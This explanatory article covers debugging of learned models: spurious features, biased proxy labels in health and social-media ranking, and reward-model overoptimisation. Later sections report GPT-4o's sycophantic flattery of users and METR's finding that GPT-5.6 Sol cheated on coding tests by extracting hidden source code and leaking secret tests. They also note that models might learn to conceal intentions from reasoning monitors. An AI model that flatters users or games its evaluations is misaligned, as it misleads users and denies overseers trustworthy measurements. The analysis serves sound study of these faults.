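# Debugging opaque machine-learning models: spurious correlations, proxy objectives, loss of local control and amplified bias

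## What changes when a learned model replaces written rules

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers choose its general form and collect examples labelled with the right answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for each input, until its answers fit the examples. Such models recognise speech, rank web pages and find disease in X-rays, often better than any hand-written program. Many are also opaque, meaning that a person cannot read the learned procedure from the parameters, even with full access to them. When an opaque model goes wrong, engineers have no written rule to find and correct.

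Model debugging is the work of finding and fixing these faults. Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, described it as an emerging discipline that borrows from software testing, traditional model diagnostics and model risk management. Its differences from ordinary debugging are easiest to see in a task that engineers have done both with written rules and with a learned model.

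### Ranking search results by formula and by training

The older way to rank the pages that match a search query is with a formula. Okapi BM25, for example, scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, with more weight for rare words and a correction for the page's length. Google's ranking began in that style, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes from the antitrust case against the company. Google combines more than a hundred raw signals into a smaller set of top-level signals, and combines those into one final score. During the call, Nayak typed in a query and opened an internal debugging window that showed the total score for each of the ten results and its score on every top-level signal. He could compare any two results signal by signal.

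Engineers can find and fix faults in a hand-crafted search signal. One early signal measured how often users clicked a link out of the times they saw it. Links near the top get clicks partly because of their position, so the signal would have kept whatever was already first in first place. A Google engineer wrote a modified version that took position into account. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records Kim, another Google engineer, explaining that the vast majority of signals are hand-crafted so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". He said Microsoft's systems, which rely more on learning, are hard to fix because it is hard to know where to look. Google was the defendant and its lawyers were on the call, so his comparison with a rival should be given somewhat less weight. Hand-crafted signals still depend on data, since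 engineers fit most of them as curves to page content, clicks and human ratings, but each curve is simple enough for a person to plot it and change its threshold.

A learned ranker replaces all those pieces with one trained model. People grade many results for sample queries, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its ordering agrees with the grades. According to Towards Data Science's *When to use a machine learned vs. score-based search ranker*, learning from data usually works better than building engineers' intuitions into a score, provided the grades measure the right thing. The drawback is that engineers can no longer make a quick fix to the score and must instead look for better data, input features or training settings. Most search engines with a learned ranker therefore keep a few manual controls as well, such as blacklists and forced positions.

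In January 2026 the social network X published the code for a feed-ranking system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. According to xAI's *x-algorithm*, the documentation for the code, a neural network predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and the final score is a weighted combination of the predictions. A person can follow the formula that combines the predictions, but the reasons the network expects one post to get a reply and another to get none are spread over its parameters.

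Written rules can also become too complex to maintain. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practices, Zinkevich recommends starting with a simple heuristic but calls a complex one "unmaintainable" and finds a learned model easier to update. Towards Data Science estimates that a good engineer may need months to absorb the intuitions built into an old hand-tuned score. Still, a patient engineer can trace a bad result through complicated rules to a written cause, which an opaque model lacks.

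### Why each debugging step gets harder

A programmer with a bug report reproduces the fault, finds the line responsible, changes it and reruns the tests. A single bad output from a learned model is usually easy to reproduce by giving a fixed model the same input again, but doing so establishes little. Every learned model gets some cases wrong, and whatever causes one error may also make the model right on thousands of similar cases. A fault worth fixing is a pattern across many cases, so somebody has to collect those cases and notice the pattern. Some faults never produce a striking error, because learned systems adjust to stale data and go on performing reasonably well. Zinkevich recounts that a data table used by Google's Play store was stale for six months, and engineers learned how much this had reduced installs only when they refreshed the table and installs rose by 2%.

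A learned model also has no single line of code that someone can find and correct when it makes a mistake. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had 6,963,081 parameters, according to the journal version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and the researchers describe the methods for identifying which features drove its predictions as inexact. Secrecy makes a model harder to check, but disclosing it would not solve the problem. The textbook chapter *Explainability* discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics could not inspect the model, and according to the chapter, they probably could not easily have audited thousands or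 millions of parameters even with access. Researchers trained a scorecard on the same data, using five factors drawn from a person's age and arrest record. It was about as accurate as the commercial tools, and a judge can check it by hand.

To change a learned model's behaviour, engineers change the data, the training target or the settings, and train it again. Each training run of a neural network can settle on a different solution, so Zinkevich warns that it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the change or from chance. A change also rarely affects only what the engineers meant to alter. Sculley, Holt and colleagues named this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, and *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) lists the same entanglement among the problems of systems built from several AI agents.

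The remaining option is to rerun the tests. A software test specifies the correct output for a given input. Nobody can do this for every possible X-ray, so the main way to test a learned model is to run it on another sample of data, and the value of that test depends on where the sample comes from.

### Training, testing and groups

Each training example pairs an input x, such as an X-ray, with a label y, the answer on record for it. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between the model's output f(x; θ) and the label into a number. Ordinary training, in technical language empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all N examples as small as possible:

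average loss = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N; θ), y_N)]

*UNMASK* (2026), a study of misleading cues in text classifiers, uses this standard form. The formula contains outputs and labels, but no term for how the model produces its outputs.

Engineers set part of the data aside before they train a model. Zech and colleagues used the common three-way split: one part to fit the parameters, one to choose settings and decide when to stop, and one to measure the finished model. That last measurement is a held-out test, which uses examples from the same source that were not used in training. It catches overfitting, in which a model has memorised quirks of its training examples and fails on new ones. It doesn't catch reliance on a cue that runs through the whole source, because a random split puts the cue in every part. Won et al. (2025), in *SpurBreast*, built a set of breast MRI scans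 to study this problem. They made the tumour label correlate with features such as ethnicity in the training and validation data but not in the test data, so a model that exploits the correlation can score well in validation and then lose that advantage in the final test.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It happens when a model is used in a new hospital, for example, or as time passes, which is why Zinkevich tells engineers who train on data up to 5 January to test on data from 6 January onwards. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen data set. Zech's network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on X-rays. Engineers also fine-tune a model to repair it, since this avoids training again from scratch.

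A model can have high average accuracy on a test set but unacceptably low accuracy on some groups within it, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes. In debugging, a group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of some suspect cue, such as diseased patients whose X-rays lack a certain mark. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

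### The two-hospital example

Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays to train a model, 500 of diseased patients and 500 of healthy ones. Its technicians place a metal marker in the corner of some images, mostly on a ward where the patients are sicker. As a result, the marker appears on 450 of the diseased patients' X-rays and 50 of the healthy patients'. A second hospital, which uses no markers, wants to adopt the model.

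Training might produce a marker model, which predicts "diseased" whenever it detects the marker and "healthy" otherwise. It might instead produce a lung model, which uses only the appearance of the lungs and is right 85% of the time in every group.

| Group | X-rays | Marker model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, marker | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| Diseased, no marker | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, marker | 50 | 0% | 85% |
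| Healthy, no marker | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |

A held-out test set from the first hospital has the same proportions, so the marker model scores five points higher on it than the other model. But the marker model's worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 85% for the other model. At the second hospital, the marker model labels everyone healthy and misses every diseased patient. Overall accuracy could hide this failure, because the model would still score 90% if only one patient in ten were ill.

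The numbers are invented, but a real case closely resembles the example. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their network reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Sorting the pooled patients by hospital alone gave 0.861.

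To test whether the hospital was responsible, the researchers built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia was equally common in the Mount Sinai and NIH images, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the two scores moved in opposite directions, as expected if the network had learned to rely on the source of the image. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped to reveal the source. Removing it would not have been enough, according to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, because the hospital could be identified from most regions of an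 image alone.

### Four faults

The marker is a spurious feature, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it, or should not be used, when the model is deployed. A decision strategy that relies on such a feature is a shortcut. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to its questioner's involuntary movements. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

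*UNMASK* defines a label y and an attribute a as a suspect pair if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The marker meets this criterion because it raises the probability of disease from 50% to 90%, but a genuine shadow on the lung would meet it too. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to judge which suspect pairs are spurious. A trained model may also rely on only some of these pairs, so a correlation in the data does not prove a fault in the model.

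That judgement depends on what the model is for. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which therefore appears in many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung". In an emergency department, a model that detects tubes would miss untreated patients, as *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* points out. The tube would be good evidence for a clerk counting treated cases in an archive.

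A different fault arises when the label is a poor proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that engineers train a model on in place of the outcome people care about. Almost every project needs one, because nobody can directly record whether a user is satisfied. Zinkevich imagines an app store whose ranker maximises installs. A search for "free games" returns a gag app, and an engineer adds an input that identifies gag apps so that the ranker can demote them. If people do install the gag app, the new input will not have the effect the engineer wants, because showing the app increases installs. More varied data can expose a shortcut, but it will not expose a bad proxy if every new example carries the same kind of label.

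Local control is the ability to change one behaviour of a system without changing the others. People notice its loss only when they try to fix something. When the lung model replaces the marker model, it detects diseased patients without markers, but it misses 15% of the diseased patients with markers, all of whom the old model caught.

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs are more skewed than its training data. No single prediction reveals it, so an auditor has to compare rates. At the first hospital, 90% of patients with a marker are diseased, but the marker model predicts disease for 100% of them. If the marker were a patient's sex or race, the same arithmetic would describe discrimination. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* states that models can treat demographic attributes as spurious features, which leads to systematic errors on minority subgroups.

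A model that relies on a spurious correlation can amplify bias. Training on a proxy objective can lead a model to rely on such a correlation, as when training on clicks rewards a ranker for favouring whatever is already at the top. Where local control is poor, fixing any of these problems can introduce another. As Sculley and colleagues warn, a live system may also influence which data it learns from next. A small skew in its output can therefore return as training data.

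### The order of work

It makes sense to check the label or reward first, because no later repair helps a model that is learning the wrong thing well. The next step is to audit the training data to find cues like the marker and explain why the model learns to rely on them. Engineers then choose the kind of model. Some kinds let people read and edit what they have learned, which is how doctors could spot that a pneumonia model counted asthma as a sign of low risk. Engineers test the trained model on separate groups, at new sites and on altered inputs, and then search for misleading cues that nobody has thought of yet. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) offers surgical researchers a checklist in much the same order. It begins with clinicians' knowledge of which variables could not plausibly cause the outcome, moves on to data collection and auditing, and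 ends with controlled changes to the suspect factors.

When a test reveals a fault, developers need to trace it to the data, the reward or the internal feature behind it, since a repair aimed at the wrong cause may only hide the symptom. Retraining can then reduce the model's reliance on a known cue. After every repair, developers also need to check whether other behaviours changed unintentionally and whether the model has amplified the bias in the data. Hall and Burt add that a model's accuracy and fairness can drift with the conditions it works in, so the checks have to continue for as long as the model is in use.

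## Checking that the label or reward measures what is wanted

A held-out test compares a model's outputs with labels, so it cannot reveal a fault in the labels. Suppose the first hospital in the two-hospital example took its labels from treatment records, and 40 of its 500 "healthy" patients were ill but had never received a diagnosis. A model that correctly flagged those 40 would lose four percentage points of accuracy, and training would push it to stop flagging them.

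To check a label, someone has to compare it with evidence from outside the training data. The work has four steps:

1. Write down the outcome wanted, without mentioning any data set.
2. Write down what the label records, and who records it.
3. List the people and circumstances that could make the two differ.
4. Find an independent measure of the outcome, and use it to compare people to whom the model gives equal scores.

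The test compares people with equal scores, rather than whole groups, because a good model should give a sicker group higher scores on average. But people with the same score should be about equally ill on average, whichever group they belong to. If R is the score, H is the independent measure of health and E is the average, the test is whether E[H | R = r, group A] = E[H | R = r, group B] at every score r.

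*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for hospital models, uses the term label bias for the result of training on a biased proxy. The checklist's first stage, when developers define the model, includes checking whether the target is an appropriate proxy. The paper's example is a health-care algorithm whose label looked reasonable.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

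US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used tools.

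The algorithm was meant to predict a patient's future need for care, but its label was the total medical spending on that patient in the following year. Its inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and detailed costs, but not race.

Need and spending differ whenever someone is ill and does not get care. Every patient in the study had insurance, but an insured patient may still lack transport or time off work. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients trust the health system less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

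The researchers had records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, they had the algorithm's score and data on later spending and health. They measured health using laboratory results, blood pressure and the number of active chronic conditions. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

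At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. The groups' average scores were almost the same, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients, but Black patients averaged 1.9 active conditions and white patients 1.2.

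Testing the algorithm against its own label would have revealed very little wrong, because it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

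To measure the gap's effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an algorithm without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays (which better care might avoid), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For each model, the table describes the patients held out of training whom the model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

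| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these models would have seemed a sensible way to find high-risk patients, but the choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The resulting 26.7% is still well below the simulated 46.5%, probably partly because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which is not available when a model makes its prediction.

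Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested changing only the label, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With that label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

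That is strong evidence that the label caused most of the fault, though the exact percentage is less certain. The new label included a measure of health, so the test was close to what the new model had learned to predict. Chronic conditions also enter a patient's record only after a diagnosis, and people with poor access to doctors get fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate the remaining gap. The laboratory results help because they don't depend on a doctor's judgement, but somebody still has to order the laboratory tests. Changing the label also leaves a larger assumption in place. The programmes exist to help the patients who would benefit most, and the health systems assume that these are the sickest ones.

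Similar mismatches are common. Hiring tools may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' biases. Policing tools predict recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch.

### Engagement as a stand-in for what people value

Social media companies have an abundant label in engagement, the record of what users click, reply to or linger on. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would stay on it for at least two minutes. The desired outcome is harder to define, but one candidate is that users see posts they would choose to see if asked. People also stop to read, or reply to, posts that annoy them, so a post can get high engagement from users who would not have chosen to see it.

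Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. As a baseline, the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

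Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the baseline's, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the baseline ratings spread), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the baseline's overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Engagement therefore failed as a proxy for what users said they wanted mainly on political tweets.

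Twitter's own experiments had shown that users spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking than without it, so the ranking was a success by that measure. But time spent is itself a form of engagement, and researchers needed a survey to find out that users didn't want the political tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

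One fix is to rank tweets by what users say they want. The researchers simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each user valued most out of the roughly twenty that user had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The selection also contained fewer tweets of any kind from political opponents. Breaking ties between equally valued tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

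It is unclear how far these results would apply to a working platform. A platform can choose from far more than twenty tweets, and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. The volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues also discuss experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

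### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Many tasks, such as explaining a contract, have no existing record of correct answers to use as labels. Developers of language models therefore show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use its score to train the language model.

The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r(x, a) be the score of answer a to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

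P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that scores two points more than its rival has an 88% chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a constant that controls how noisy people's choices are. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

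loss = −(1/M) × [log P(winner₁ preferred to loser₁) + … + log P(winner_M preferred to loser_M)]

over the M comparisons. If the winner of a pair scores two points more than the loser, that pair adds only 0.13 to the sum inside the average. If it scores two points less, the pair adds 2.13.

The loss depends on which answer the person chose, not on why. Suppose people tend to prefer longer answers because they usually contain more information. A reward model can reduce its loss by learning to recognise information or by learning to measure length, and length is much easier to measure. This is the same kind of shortcut as the metal marker in the X-rays, but the consequences are worse. The X-ray model only read images that others had taken, whereas a language model produces the answers that the reward model scores, so training can steer it towards whatever the reward model overrates.

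### Goodhart's law

Developers can optimise against a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods favour answers with high scores, which may be good answers or ones the reward model overrates.

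Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant to distinguish several ways this happens.

The mildest involves only random error. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution. The highest-scoring answers will tend to be those with lucky noise, and the expected gain in quality is

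gain in quality = gain in score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var measures spread. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Optimisation is then wasteful, but it never makes answers worse, because a higher score still means higher expected quality.

Quality can fall when optimisation takes the language model outside the range of answers that people compared. If most answers in the training data are a few paragraphs long and the longer ones really are better, a reward model that learns "longer is better" from them will still reward extra length at twenty pages. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers to questions for which people would have preferred short ones. Length can also mislead within the normal range, because even if informative answers happen to be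 long, making an answer longer does not make it informative.

Lastly, a model may actively manipulate the measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the patterns they had found might no longer hold once models could.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues studied how quickly a reward model becomes less reliable as a language model is optimised against it. This required far more preference judgements than they could afford to buy, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled the preferred answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each of these proxies, and tracked the gold score as the proxy score rose.

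They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised language model π and the original π₀. This is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers y that the optimised model writes, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed two formulas:

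best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the errors offset that improvement. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, and the gain is gone by d = 5. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think quality was still improving.

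The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons generally helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

These experiments used language models from the GPT-3 series, so their constants provide little information about current systems. The set-up also leaves out the errors people can make by choosing an answer that only looks right, because the gold model's choices were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

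Some newer methods train a language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Adding a correction for length to the training objective changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but it did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Penalising one known cue evidently leaves others for the model to exploit. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones.

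### How much optimisation the data can support

Since quality rises before it falls, developers can try to stop near the peak. A common method is to reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early, because at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

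Another method is to collect new comparisons as training proceeds and fit a new reward model to them. The new comparisons cover the kinds of answer that the language model now writes, so the reward model no longer has to extrapolate as far. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the reinforcement learning formula gives a total of

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

which is β × d × log k more than a single round achieves. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k. Fresh rounds also do nothing about the waste from random noise, which is part of α.

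Neither method gives a stopping point in advance. Aouad and colleagues derived a rule for this based on how many comparisons the developers have. They treat choosing an answer as picking the best of several random draws. If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N independent draws beats the average by at most σ × √(2 log N). A data set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction p of them is relevant to a new prompt, so no use of the data can gain more than about σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Separately, a model with KL divergence K from the original cannot gain more than σ × √(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies.

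Developers should therefore let K grow roughly in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, while a larger one mostly lets the model exploit errors. The attainable gain also grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the gain by only about 41%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. As in the 2022 experiments, though, a model's preferences counted as the truth. The theory allows for people who sometimes choose at random, but not for people who consistently prefer the wrong thing.

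### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI ran into that problem when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

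OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

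This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own model, and the company did not report retraining the model without each change to see which ones mattered. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, because a user presses the thumbs-up button right after reading an answer and may discover only weeks later that the advice was bad. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first post about the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

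OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations, which included mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those with the new model seemed to like it, but this was much less reassuring than it appeared, because a model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval.

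The best independent evidence came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later described as the wrong decision.

### Models that earn the score without doing the task

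When human ratings are unreliable, developers can instead reward something a computer can check, such as whether a model's code passes a set of tests. The check is exact, but passing the tests is still a proxy for writing a program that works. A model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates its "50% time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more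 often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
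|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

None of the three ways of handling cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the resulting figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

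The cheating happened during an evaluation, so it does not prove that OpenAI's training rewarded the same behaviour. METR also notes that how the instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats. Still, the cheating shows that the manipulation Gao and colleagues left out of their 2022 experiments now occurs often enough to make a leading capability measurement unusable.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

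Only a better label would have fixed the health algorithm. Training it less thoroughly would have made its cost predictions less accurate, but it would still have ranked patients by cost. Changing the label required no new training method, but it did require people who understood health care and a hospital that already recorded chronic conditions. Other developers may not have such data. Platforms seldom learn what users say they want to see, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, so engagement remains the main target for ranking. A corrected measure is usually another proxy, so someone has to put it through the same four steps.

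Limiting optimisation is more useful when a measure works at first but fails as the model is optimised further against it. Developers do not have to know which error the model would have exploited, but they give up some improvement and need a trusted measure to detect when quality starts to fall. The experiments used a gold model for this. In practice, developers have to use new human judgements, and if the people making them also enjoy flattery, the measured quality may never fall.

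Checks can catch errors that the reward misses if they are really independent. Some developers train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, so that a language model gains less from an answer that only one of them overrates. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces overoptimisation. It should help least with errors that the human raters made consistently, since every reward model trained on their choices will tend to learn them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, a fault it now knew about, and said that it would let poor behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also committed to taking testers' impressions seriously, which might help it catch unfamiliar faults too.

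A check can also lose its value if developers train against it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read this text for signs of cheating. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning text, because such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. METR also says it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think an ordinary evaluation before release can determine whether a model has improved or is avoiding detection, because outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

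## Auditing the training data for misleading cues

A model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels. Even if every diagnosis in the two-hospital example were right, training would still favour the marker, because it predicts the first hospital's labels better than the lungs do. A data audit looks for such cues before anyone relies on a model trained on the data. The right measurements depend on why training adopts these cues.

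### Why the most accurate classifier follows the marker

Suppose a classifier has two pieces of evidence about each X-ray: whether it shows a marker, and whether the lungs look diseased, a reading that is right 85% of the time. The odds of disease start at 1, because half the patients are diseased. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much more often it occurs in diseased patients than in healthy ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

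log-odds of disease = 0 ± ln(0.90/0.10) ± ln(0.85/0.15) = 0 ± 2.20 ± 1.73

Each sign is plus if the evidence points to disease and minus if it points to health. When the marker is present but the lungs look healthy, the total is just under +0.5, which means a 61% chance of disease. The most accurate classifier therefore follows the marker whenever the two cues conflict. This happens on 220 of the 1,000 X-rays, and following the marker gives the correct diagnosis on 135 of those.

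This classifier gives the same yes-or-no answers as the marker model, but the lungs still affect its confidence. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, it averages 0.42 using the lungs alone, 0.33 using the marker alone and 0.22 using both. Training to reduce this loss therefore favors a classifier that uses both cues and gives the marker more weight.

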